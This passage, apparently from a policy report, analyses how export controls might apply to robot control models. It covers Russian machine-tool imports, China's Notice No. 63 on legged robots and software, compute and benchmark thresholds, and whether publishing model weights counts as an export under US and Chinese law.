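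Even a large markup on machines adds little to the price of a weapon. If a factory overpays by $300,000 for a lathe that finishes 100,000 shell bodies over its working life, the markup adds $3 to each shell. Russia pays up to about €1,050 for an older type of 152 mm shell, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service. Some of the markup also stays in Russia. Promoil's net income rose sixfold in 2023, to 2 billion roubles.

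Russia pays the markup only because it has to buy every additional machine from a seller who can charge for the risk, whereas it could copy model weights without going back to a seller.

### Quality

Russian engineers have long preferred Western machines, and some still consider Chinese ones inferior. Experts told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that China had generally not become a source of advanced machine tools. In April 2024, IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* reported that Chinese machines did not meet the standard that arms makers needed.

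None of these accounts measures the difference, and nobody seems to have published a proper comparison. Such a comparison would cover the repeatability of the machines that Russian arms factories installed in 2021 and in 2025, and the share of parts the factories had to scrap in each case.

Chinese machine tools are evidently good enough for a lot of military work. In October 2026, according to BlackSeaNews, Ukrainian military intelligence published details of about 30 pieces of foreign equipment at factories involved in making Russian ballistic missiles, and said the factories were using more Chinese machine tools. Fitting a Chinese machine with a Fanuc controller also narrows the gap between it and a Japanese machine. Any loss of quality would probably matter more for guidance components and engines than for shell bodies, which have looser tolerances.

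### Service and spare parts

By 2023, 63–65% of the capital equipment in Russia's defence and related industries was worn out or near the end of its service life, according to Borovikov and colleagues. Cutting off repairs could therefore have hurt these industries as much as cutting off new machines.

Russian factories have kept at least some of their Western machines running. In *Investigation*, Yurchenko (2026) analysed a leaked list of contracts from Galika-Service, the Russian arm of a Swiss machine tool dealer. The contracts ran from 2024 to late 2025 and covered 87 companies, 51 of them in the defence sector. The largest customer was Kalashnikov, which makes rifles, drones and guided missiles. Internal documents listed the employees who searched worldwide for Western spare parts.

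The contracts together were worth less than $3 million, or about $34,000 per customer. Such small sums are hard to find in trade statistics, and parts fit in ordinary parcels. The leak does not include the repairs that Galika-Service could not do, so the number of idle machines is unknown.

Spare parts do give the coalition a hold over machines that Russia already owns, whereas model weights never wear out.

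### Weapons output

Russian production of 152 mm shells quadrupled to 1 million in the first year of the war, and Borovikov and colleagues expected 1.3 million new shells in 2024. Bilousova and colleagues cite Ukrainian government estimates that missile output grew from about 50 a month in 2022 to 115 at the end of 2023. Borovikov and colleagues conclude that efforts to limit the whole industry's access to key materials and equipment have "struggled to measurably restrict" its growth.

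The Bank of Finland, by contrast, concluded that sanctions had succeeded in limiting Russia's access to critical goods. The two verdicts can both be true, because the Bank was assessing what Russia could buy rather than what it produced. Russia may have paid more, received fewer or worse goods of some kinds, and still made far more shells than before.

The early growth is a poor test of controls on new machines. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) attributes most of the increase in artillery ammunition production in 2022 and 2023 to Russia bringing idle capacity back into use. A factory that restarts an old production line doesn't need many imported machines. The later growth came mainly from new investment, but by then Russia had spent a year and a half stocking up while the coalition concentrated on microchips.

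Other shortages also make the effect of the controls hard to isolate. Russia lacked an estimated 4.8 million workers in 2023, and CNC machines help make up for missing workers, so controls on them should hurt more than usual. But if a plant was already short of explosives or skilled operators, an extra lathe would not have raised its output.

Output would probably have risen somewhat more without the controls, since finding machines took money and engineers' time that could have been used elsewhere. No good estimate exists of how much more. The loss was probably small for artillery shells and could have been larger for precision weapons, but the public evidence on precision weapons is too poor to tell.

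### Data that could settle the question

Promoil's catalogue may provide some of the missing evidence. It gives prices in yuan, and investigators have matched several of its models to the Chinese and Taiwanese originals. Comparing the price of each matched model with what a Chinese factory pays for the same machine would separate the markup from differences in quality.

Complete Russian customs records for 2024 to 2026 would be even more useful if they listed each machine's model, age and number of axes. They would then show whether Russia replaced five-axis Hermle machines with equivalents or with simpler ones. Order and installation dates from arms factories would show delays, and maintenance logs would show how long machines stood idle for lack of a part.

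To estimate the effect on weapons, researchers could compare factories that relied on German and Japanese machines before 2022 with similar ones that relied on Chinese and Russian machines:

$$E=(Y_{W,1}-Y_{W,0})-(Y_{C,1}-Y_{C,0})$$

Here $Y$ is the logarithm of a factory's average output, so that factories of different sizes can be compared. $W$ stands for the factories with Western and Japanese machines, $C$ for the others, and 0 and 1 for the periods before and after the controls. A clearly negative $E$ would mean that the controls probably held back the factories that depended most on those machines. The Russian government could distort the result by giving the hardest-hit factories first choice of imported machines, so researchers would also need to know which factories received them.

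## Defining a robot control model precisely enough to control it

An official can decide whether a mill needs an export licence by counting its axes and looking up its repeatability. The first premise holds for robot control models only if someone can describe them about as precisely.

China has recently tried to describe robot software for an export list. On 30 November 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and customs administration issued *公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026), or Notice No. 63. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence for certain legged robots and robot joints, and for a wide range of software and technology. The ministry will approve applications that meet its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026).

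### Limits for robots and joints

Entry 2B905 covers a legged robot that meets any one of these limits:

| Feature | Robot that walks on feet | Robot with wheels on its legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg or more loaded and with battery, or 65 kg or more without battery | Same |
| Stable operation | At 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
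| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

The entry also covers integrated joints, which combine a motor, gearbox, position sensor and drive electronics in one unit. A joint needs a licence only if its maker designed it specially for a robot covered by the table and it exceeds both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight. A 2.5 kg joint with 220 newton-metres of torque falls outside the entry because it delivers only 88 newton-metres per kilogram. The Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报 wrongly presented the two limits as alternatives in *机器人出口新规发布* (2026).

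The limits are less precise than they look, because the notice gives no test method. A robot's range depends on its speed, load and the ground it walks on. By contrast, China's general control list, *中华人民共和国两用物项出口管制清单*, sets detailed test conditions for machine tools, including the permitted variation in the power supply. The communications limit is also imprecise, because the notice does not define 电台, which usually means a dedicated radio set. If the term included Wi-Fi, nearly every legged robot would need a licence.

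Customs officers have a partial remedy. If a robot comes close to a limit, the exporter must enter its actual figures on the customs declaration, and officers can hold the goods while they question those figures.

The machine entry largely excludes humanoids, because a note exempts robots with one or two legs unless they can be joined together into a robot that the entry covers. Several English-language reports missed this. Slashdot's *China Curbs Some Humanoid Robot Exports Over Security Concerns* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the controls could cover humanoids as well as robot dogs. Modern Robotics' *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) says that small humanoids are below the weight limit, but ordinary humanoids are excluded whatever their weight. The article acknowledges that it was written without seeing the full list.

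Gao Junyao, a robotics researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, confirmed in 央广网's *部分腿式机器人为何启动出口管制？* (2026) that the export controls on some legged robots do not cover humanoids. He explained that four-legged robots cross rough ground better than wheeled or tracked ones and can carry sensors, explosives or guns. Cheap ones could also attack in large groups.

### Software and technology without limits

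Entry 2D905 covers four kinds of software: robot operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to cloud servers, and systems for collecting data and training models. Entry 2E905 covers ten kinds of technology, including dexterous hands, merging data from several sensors, control of movement and work, task decisions, navigation and cooperation between robots. Neither entry has a performance limit.

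Both entries apply to items "specially designed for all types of legged robots" (专门设计用于所有类型的腿式机器人). The ministry almost certainly means software for any type of legged robot. Read very literally, the phrase could mean only software that works on every type, which would leave almost nothing to control.

The technology controls cover humanoids, because the notice defines a legged robot as a mobile robot that moves on one or more legs, and the note about one- and two-legged robots narrows only the machine entry. A Chinese company could therefore export a humanoid without a licence under this notice but still need one to export technology that makes it walk. *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December* (Stan, 2026) and *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (TechNode, 2026) both describe this difference correctly.

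China's existing entry for machine-tool controller software is much narrower than entry 2D905. It has nearly the same axis threshold and exemption for unlisted machines as 2D002. Entry 2D905 has neither, so it covers a simulator for a toy robot dog even if the toy needs no licence.

A plausible reason for leaving out the limits is that a legged robot's speed and jumping distance depend partly on its control model. A robot dog that jumps 50 centimetres when it leaves the factory might manage 70 after an update. If the software were not controlled, an exporter could ship the robot just below the limit and send the update later, much as a controller maker could once have added a fifth axis. The ministry's published reasons are more general. It told reporters that the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

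### "Specially designed" and basic research

The words "specially designed" narrow the software and technology entries considerably. Under China's control list, an item is specially designed if someone developed it for a particular purpose and it has unique properties. In the list's example, a device designed for a missile counts if it has no other function or use. By that test, a simulator that trains only robot dogs needs a licence, but one that also trains factory arms probably does not.

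Elsewhere, the same list uses a broader term, "designed or modified", which covers items that also have other uses. Its example is a titanium pump designed for a missile, which is covered even though it could pump other corrosive liquids. The narrower term spares general-purpose tools, but it also makes the control easy for developers to avoid. A company could add support for one fixed arm to its robot-dog software and argue that the software now has another use. Officials might reject an obvious trick, but many developers already train on several kinds of robot for good technical reasons.

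The notice also has an exception for basic research, but it covers only technology for controlling movement and work (item f of the ten), not simulators, training systems, navigation or task decisions. A laboratory abroad that studies the mechanics of walking could receive a walking controller without a licence. But a VLA interprets images, chooses actions and computes movements in a single network, so the exception would cover only one of its functions and the others would remain listed.

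The control list does have a general exemption for technology "in basic scientific research", which may cover some of the other nine items. If it does, the special exception adds little. The ministry may have added the exception to free existing control technology that a laboratory *uses* for basic research, even if the technology did not come out of such research. The list defines basic research as work without a specific practical aim, and a project to make a humanoid load a dishwasher would be hard to fit into that definition. The general exemption also covers only technology, so it would not help someone exporting a simulator.

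### Are weights software or technology?

Notice No. 63 never mentions weights, and they do not fit easily into either of its categories.

The control list defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or convert into executable form. Weights are numbers that a program reads and multiplies, so a file of weights may not count as software, although the code that runs the model clearly does. Entry 2D905 lists "model training systems", which produce weights, but not the models themselves.

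The case for classifying weights as technology is stronger. The list defines technology much as Western lists do, as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and its examples of technical data include 模型, "models". That word doesn't settle whether weights count, because the wording closely follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group's older definition, whose drafters were probably thinking of scale models and mathematical models. Technology in this sense is also something a person learns from, and nobody can learn how to build a better humanoid by reading its weights.

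Even so, the ministry would probably treat the weights as technology. Otherwise, an exporter would need a licence for a manual explaining how to control the robot but not for the file that controls it. The US also set a precedent in January 2025 with a rule that gave the weights of certain advanced closed models their own entry, 4E091, according to the Chinese translation *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), and the E in that number stands for technology.

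### Four cases

Suppose that a Chinese developer sends each of the following items privately to a customer abroad, so that the public-domain exclusion does not apply.

A model that packs boxes with two arms bolted to a table needs no licence under the notice, because it wasn't designed for a legged robot. The notice lists arm design and dexterous hands only if they are specially designed for robots with legs. The older robot entry on China's list would not apply either, since it covers only robots for unusual work, as the Western lists do.

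The developer would still have to check other rules. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Han Kun, describes two overlapping Chinese systems: export controls on dual-use items, and an older catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. An item the notice doesn't cover may still be in the catalogue.

**A whole-body model for a humanoid** coordinates the legs, trunk and arms so the robot can carry a crate upstairs. If the model works only on legged robots, it is specially designed for them and fits both "control of movement and work" and "task decisions". It probably needs a licence, provided weights count as technology.

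The rules are harder to apply when the developer ships the model inside a humanoid. The control list also covers an item that is a main component of another product, if someone can remove it and use it elsewhere. A buyer who can copy the weights from the robot's computer may be able to do this with the model. A licence for a listed machine includes the minimum technology needed to run it, but an unlisted humanoid has no licence that could include the model. The Chinese humanoid maker UBTech said that, as it understands the policy, the notice has no direct effect on its business and products (易玉琴, 2026, *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？*). That is a fair reading of the machine entry but a less certain one of the technology entry.

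**A training toolkit for four-legged robots.** The toolkit contains a simulator and programs that teach a robot dog to walk. This is the clearest of the four cases, because the toolkit is ordinary software and two of the four items in 2D905 describe it. It needs a licence whatever the robot's size or speed, even if the customer is a university. If the same toolkit were built for all kinds of robots, 2D905 would probably not cover it.

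A general multimodal model trained on text, images and video for use as an assistant can also steer a robot, as GPT-6 Astra can. It needs no licence under the notice, even if it controls a robot dog better than any specialised model does, because its many other uses mean that it is not specially designed for legged robots.

The answer could change if the developer fine-tuned the model for a robot dog. Developers often store the changes from fine-tuning in a small separate file called an adapter. This adapter would be useful only with the dog, so it might need a licence even if the much larger model did not.

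The notice works best for the toolkit, the item least like a robot control model. For the two most capable items, the answer depends on an undefined category and on whether the developer intended other uses.

### Training compute

Regulators of AI have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model, to decide which models to control. An estimate takes one line:

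$$C = H \times 3600 \times P \times u$$

Here $H$ is the number of hours of work by graphics processors (GPU-hours), and 3,600 converts hours to seconds. $P$ is a processor's peak number of operations per second, and $u$ is utilisation, the fraction of that peak it achieves in practice. Developers seldom report utilisation, but 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run training job.

OpenVLA's developers trained it for 14 days on 64 NVIDIA A100 processors, or about 21,500 GPU-hours. An A100 can do $3.12\times10^{14}$ operations per second at the precision normally used for training. So

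$$C = 21{,}500 \times 3600 \times 3.12\times10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 10^{22}$$

The American rule on closed weights used a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, about 10,000 times the estimated compute used to train OpenVLA. OpenVLA's 64 processors would have needed roughly 400 years to reach it. Assuming perfect utilisation would raise the compute estimate by a factor of only 2.5.

OpenVLA started from a language model, Meta's Llama 2, so a fair count of its training compute might include Llama 2's training too. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 used newer H100 processors, which are about three times as fast as the ones used for OpenVLA.

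| Training run | GPU-hours | Operations at 40% utilisation | Threshold divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, training on robot data | 21,500 (A100) | $1.0\times10^{22}$ | 10,000 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 184,320 (A100) | $8.3\times10^{22}$ | 1,200 |
| GR00T N1, main training run | 50,000 (H100) | $7.1\times10^{22}$ | 1,400 |

The newest models use more compute, but a developer could increase GR00T N1's compute a thousandfold and still be under the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help much. A threshold of $5\times10^{22}$ would cover GR00T N1, but it would also cover many language models that do not control robots by themselves, including Llama 2 from 2023.

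Compute has advantages as a legal test. The developer knows the figure before training ends and can support it with data centre records. Inspectors and developers do not have to agree on what the model is good at. But the same amount of compute can train a chatbot or a weather forecasting model, so the figure alone does not identify a robot control model.

A threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would also probably cover a leading general model while missing dedicated robot control models, which fall far below it. Adapting an existing model takes even less compute. Park and colleagues give 24 hours on one processor for Cosmos Policy, which comes to about $3\times10^{19}$ operations on an H100, or about one three-millionth of the threshold. A rule could count the compute of all earlier training stages toward an adapted model's total, but then every small change to a large model would create another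 controlled item, even if the change had nothing to do with robots.

### Benchmark scores

A rule based on what a model can do would avoid that problem. China may be moving this way for AI in general. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which developers could freely release models with basic capabilities, frontier models would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. Officials would need a way to decide which tier a model belongs in.

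Repeatability works well for defining which machine tools to control because it is a property of the machine, two competent laboratories should get similar results when measuring it, and an owner can't improve it much after delivery. Success rates on robot benchmarks are weaker on all three counts.

Success rates in simulation can be measured precisely enough, but differences between them are a poor guide to performance on real robots. With 6,000 attempts and a success rate of 97%, the margin of error is less than half a percentage point. Suppose an export rule covered models that score at least 97% on LIBERO's unaltered tasks. Based on Wang and colleagues' tests, the rule would cover GR00T N1.7 and exempt π0.5. But when Wu and colleagues tried both on a real two-armed robot, π0.5 succeeded almost twice as often.

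Tests on real robots measure a model's practical ability more directly, but researchers can run far fewer attempts. The best model in the refrigerator task succeeded in nine of 15 attempts (60%). That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 36% to 80%, so an exporter whose model failed the test could reasonably ask for a retest.

Scores are also hard to compare between laboratories. A model usually needs fine-tuning before it can control the benchmark's robot, so its score depends partly on who fine-tuned it. Even within a single study by Wang and colleagues, only half of the results were strictly comparable.

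Developers normally want high scores, and much of the research on cheating concerns models that have seen the test in training. An export control based on scores would give developers a reason to seek low scores, which are much easier to get. Without lying, a company could leave the benchmark's robot out of the training data and submit a model that fails every task, knowing that customers will fine-tune it for their own robots. If a used mill's test result looks suspicious, the original maker can check it, but there is no equivalent reference for how well a model should perform.

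The best answer is for testers to fine-tune the model themselves before scoring it, using a fixed amount of data and computing. This would make it much harder to hide a skill. But the score could become outdated if someone found a better fine-tuning method a year later, as happened with OpenVLA. A mill's scatter limits how much its owner can improve it, but nobody knows of a similar limit for a trained model.

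### Intended purpose

Lawmakers could avoid measurement by asking what the developer made the model for, which is roughly what "specially designed" does. This works while different robots need different models, but works badly once a general model learns the same skill as a specialized one.

Suppose one Chinese company sells a model that steers four-legged robots across rubble, and needs a licence for every foreign customer. Another sells a general assistant. The assistant's spring version cannot control a four-legged robot, but its autumn version does so better than the specialised model. The second company did not aim for this and may not have tested for it. The licensing rule still does not cover the assistant, so foreign buyers can get the best rubble-crossing model without a licence, and the rule would gradually come to cover only the weaker products.

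This is already more than a thought experiment for arms, since GPT-6 Astra has outdone specialised models on some simulated tasks.

The machine-tool entries cover general machines and exempt special-purpose ones. Notice No. 63 does the opposite for robot software, so a developer can escape the control by making the product more general.

China could switch to its broader term, "designed or modified". That would cover a general model whose developer had deliberately added data from legged robots, even if most customers used it for something else. But it still wouldn't cover a model that developed a skill nobody planned, and it would discourage developers from looking closely at their training data.

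A test based purely on capability would cover both. In *Every connected robot is a dual-use device*, Revelli, who runs the company volta.ai, argues that export law has always judged an item by what it can do rather than by what someone intends. He or she is right about the general idea of dual use, although control lists also rely heavily on design purpose, as this notice does. The drawback of a capability test is its breadth. If a general model can control a robot dog, its developer would need a licence to send it to a foreign law firm that only wants help with contracts.

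### The best case for a workable definition

None of this means that a usable definition is impossible. The controller entries already define software by its function, and Notice No. 63 already has physical limits for legged robots. An export list could combine the two. A possible entry would be:

An export control could cover the trained parameters of a neural network, with or without the software that runs them, if they enable a reference four-legged robot to cross 5 km of unfamiliar rough ground without a communications link in at least 80% of attempts. The model would have to meet this threshold after no more than 24 hours of fine-tuning on one specified processor.

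This wording settles whether model weights count. It applies to both general and specialised models, so a developer can't avoid the control by adding a second use. The fine-tuning allowance covers models deliberately released unfinished. The link restriction focuses the control on robots' ability to operate without relying on radio, which has obvious military value because an enemy can jam radio links. The distance and success rate are judgement calls, as were the limits for machine tools.

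A government laboratory would keep several courses secret and change them regularly. It would need a few reference robots, because a model might work much better on one body than another. The developer could submit each major version once, as a machine-tool maker can declare a figure for a whole model line. The entry could spare harmless products by exempting models that can only follow a marked path or inspect a particular kind of plant.

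The definition of a narrow physical skill like this one could be nearly as clear as the entry for a five-axis mill. Testing would cost more, and the list would need frequent revision, but the Wassenaar states have also had to revise their machine-tool limits.

The same method works much less well for robot arms and hands. No single course can test for "most physical tasks", and the broad test based on labour statistics would take thousands of attempts with many kinds of equipment. Officials could instead test a few worrying skills, such as assembling parts to a tight tolerance. But a high score would not show whether the customer was dangerous, because a model that can fit a bearing into a weapon can also fit one into a washing machine. Licensing officers handle the same problem with five-axis mills by examining the buyer, which is feasible because relatively few people buy them.

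A general model may have hundreds of millions of users. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers could block robot commands for unlicensed users and leave the other functions open, so even a broad definition would be tolerable. Downloaded weights contain the robot skill and unrelated functions, such as contract drafting, in the same file, so requiring a licence for the file would restrict them all.

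## Whether publishing model weights can be treated as an export

The second premise of the machine-tool comparison is that a state can see a transfer and stop it. Without that ability, even a perfect definition of a robot control model would achieve little. The premise may hold when a developer sends weights to one customer, but it is much harder to defend when the developer posts them for everyone.

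### Shipping a machine and posting a file

Someone with a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download OpenVLA's weights in about 20 minutes, whereas Toshiba Machine's propeller mills could reach Leningrad only by ship.

| | Machine tool | Freely posted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Customs | Officers can open the crate and ask for the licence | The file crosses the border as ordinary internet traffic |
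| Buyer | The contract and the licence application name one | Anyone can download, often without giving a name |
| Cost of another copy | The price of another machine, about $4.35 million for each nine-axis mill | Almost nothing |
| Recall | The maker can withhold parts, service or an unlock code | The developer can delete its own page but not other people's copies |

*Just Security*, an online law and policy journal, describes US export rules as designed for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. It makes this point about chatbots with anonymous users, but free downloads of model weights fit the rules no better, because the developer does not know who receives them.

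A private transfer, such as a developer emailing unpublished weights to a robot maker abroad, is closer to the sale of a machine because it has a sender, a recipient and usually a contract. Officials still depend on the developer to apply for a licence, and SIPRI warns that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

### The public-domain exclusion

Under the general notes that apply across the entries in the Wassenaar lists, software and technology are "in the public domain" if someone has made them available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright does not count as such a restriction, so a model can qualify even if its developer keeps ownership of it.

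Section 734.7 of the US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers for dual-use items, similarly treats software and technology as "published" when the public can obtain them without restrictions on passing them on. Posting a file on an open website is enough. Most published items fall outside the regulations, including their end-use controls, although other provisions still bar Americans from directly helping certain foreign weapons programmes.

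If a control list covered a robot control model, an American company would need a licence to send the weights to an engineer in Russia, but it could generally post them publicly without one, even though the same engineer could then download them.

There are still good reasons for the exclusion. Without it, scientists would need permission to publish ordinary research, and librarians would have to check their readers' nationality. Requiring a licence for information that anyone can already find would also mainly burden the people who comply.

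Most open weights easily meet the definition, but models released with conditions are harder to classify. A ban on military use doesn't restrict sharing the file, so the exclusion probably still applies. The exclusion probably doesn't apply if the developer bans redistribution or lets only approved users download the model. A developer that tries to screen its users could therefore face export rules that a less careful competitor avoids.

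### Entry 4E091

Entry 4E091, the January 2025 control on closed model weights, was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. It exempted any model whose weights were already published. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this and other exemptions made the rule largely symbolic.

That criticism goes too far for closed models. The leading American companies kept their best weights private and would have needed a licence under the rule to send them to many foreign customers or data centres. The criticism is correct for open robot control models, however. Being public would have excluded them from the entry, and so would being far below its compute threshold.

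The entry had little practical effect. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation".

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that would have banned exporting AI models, including open ones, to China and importing them from there. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* objects that controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access. Someone who passed the check could still send the file to someone who had failed it.

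### The directive of 12 June 2026

The next American attempt concerned models that nobody could download. The American AI company Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model. *License to Model* (2026), an account by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes Fable 5 as essentially Anthropic's more restricted Mythos model with safeguards added for public use.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US. The order covered even the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

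*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The week before, it had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look actively for security risks and deal with them. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter ending the controls, which removed the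 licence requirement for exports, re-exports and transfers to foreign nationals inside the US.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

He considers the weights the best fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. But users of Fable 5 never receive them, so a control on the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a listed item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but not necessarily all answers to foreigners.

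Treating remote access to a model as an export has the weakest legal basis. US rules can treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code.

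The government's best reply is to cite distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. But Harvard Law Review draws a comparison with ordinary programs that counts against this reply. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner inside the US is not an export under the release rule.

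In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. A company sued over the directive on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

The directive worked despite the legal doubts. Anthropic could cut off every user within hours because the models ran on servers it controlled. A government could probably order the same cutoff for a hosted robot control model, and robots that depended on the cloud would stop or fall back on any smaller network they had on board.

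The developer of a robot service might be able to restrict access more selectively than the developer of a chatbot, because its customers are mainly businesses with contracts, known sites and registered machines. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such checks would be cheaper for a few thousand factories than for the general public.

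A similar letter to NVIDIA about GR00T N1.7 would have much less effect, because the company could take down only its own copy and the regulations that the letter relied on would not cover the published weights.

Developers of open models quickly used the episode to promote their work. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as free of borders, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They describe this and two similar announcements as responses to the directive. The directive plausibly explains the timing and marketing, but Z.ai can't have trained the model in a day.

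### Encryption code

The US has treated posting a file online as an export before. In the 1990s, its export rules for encryption software expressly covered putting a program on a website that foreigners could reach. Two academics challenged these controls under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish its source code or the paper describing it. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, a district court held that both were speech. An appeals panel largely agreed in 1999 but stressed that it was not declaring all software to be speech. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

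Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export the printed textbook chapter containing a program, but would need a licence for the same program in electronic form. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back without striking down the controls, and said courts should consider what the code could do when weighing the government's security interests.

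By then, the government had largely given up trying to stop publication. From January 2000, people could post encryption source code without a licence if they told the Commerce Department where they had posted it. Good encryption software was already available from many countries.

### Printed guns

The files in the dispute over printed guns were even closer to a machine's instructions. In May 2013, the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its designs for a mostly plastic, 3D-printable pistol. People had reportedly downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies remained on file-sharing sites after the group complied.

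Defense Distributed sued, and in 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the restrictions while the case continued, because it thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the temporary harm to the group's speech. The court did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the plan.

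In January 2020, the Commerce Department added an exception to the public-domain exclusion. A file posted online still needs a licence if it is ready to load into a CNC machine tool, 3D printer or similar equipment to make a firearm or its frame or receiver.

The exception for gun files is the nearest American precedent for export controls on open robot control models. It covers a file because a machine can use it directly, and posting the file doesn't remove the control. But a robot control model would be harder to identify, because it isn't tied to one product the way a gun file is. The precedent also gives little reason to expect effective enforcement, since the pistol files stayed online.

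### The free-speech argument

Opponents of a licence requirement for publishing weights can make a constitutional argument with three premises:

1. Publishing model weights is speech.
2. Requiring a licence first is a prior restraint, meaning an official barrier to speech before it takes place. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.
3. The government cannot show a danger serious enough to justify the restraint.

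The encryption cases give only limited support to the claim that weights are speech. The courts protected source code because people write and read it, but nobody can read several billion parameters that way. According to another Lawfare article, weights generally express nothing, so restricting their transfer regulates what they do rather than an idea. The claim that weights are speech is especially weak for a robot control model, because it outputs movements rather than sentences or pictures that might convey an idea.

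There is also a case for treating weights as speech, since developers often publish them so that other researchers can test their claims, and some researchers study weights directly. The paper that explains how to train a model is clearly speech, so a government that blocked the weights would still have trouble blocking the training instructions.

Even if weights are speech, a licence requirement might not face strict scrutiny, the test that requires the government to prove a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Courts usually allow more regulation when the government targets what something does. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against posting it. According to a third Lawfare article, however, many rules on AI models will probably face strict scrutiny.

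The government's case for restricting publication may therefore depend on evidence that a model is dangerous. It would struggle to justify a ban on today's open robot control models, because the marginal risk is small and a court could ask what banning an American model would achieve while Chinese ones remained available. The government would have a better case against an unpublished model with a proven, dangerous skill that no public model shared.

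In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because such a system could survive whichever view the courts took.

US courts set out what such protections require in older film censorship cases. Officials needed clear standards and a short deadline, the applicant had to be able to get a quick court decision, and the government had to justify a refusal. The June directive would be a poor model for licensing publication, since Commerce imposed it immediately without explaining its security concern in detail. The department's ordinary licensing procedure, which takes about two months, might also be too slow.

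### Posting weights from China

Chinese authorities do not seem to have said publicly whether posting weights counts as an export. China's Export Control Law covers moving a controlled item out of the country and also providing one to a foreign person or organisation. A public download could do both. But China's control list has exemptions much like those in Western lists, so weights that are already public would probably fall outside it. The question will matter more once Notice No. 63 takes effect.

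China's domestic rules also require companies to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before they offer a generative AI service to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The rules mainly cover text, images and other content offered to people in China, so they might not apply to a developer that only posted a file of robot control weights. But the system shows that officials can review a large number of models before release.

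The government can also pressure individual developers. Since 15 September 2026, it has been able to bar citizens from leaving the country if they break export-control or technology-export rules in a way that might endanger industrial or technological security. 深圳市商务发展促进中心 notes that the regulation sets no maximum length for the ban and does not require actual harm. An engineer unsure whether posting a model counts as an export would have a strong reason to ask first.

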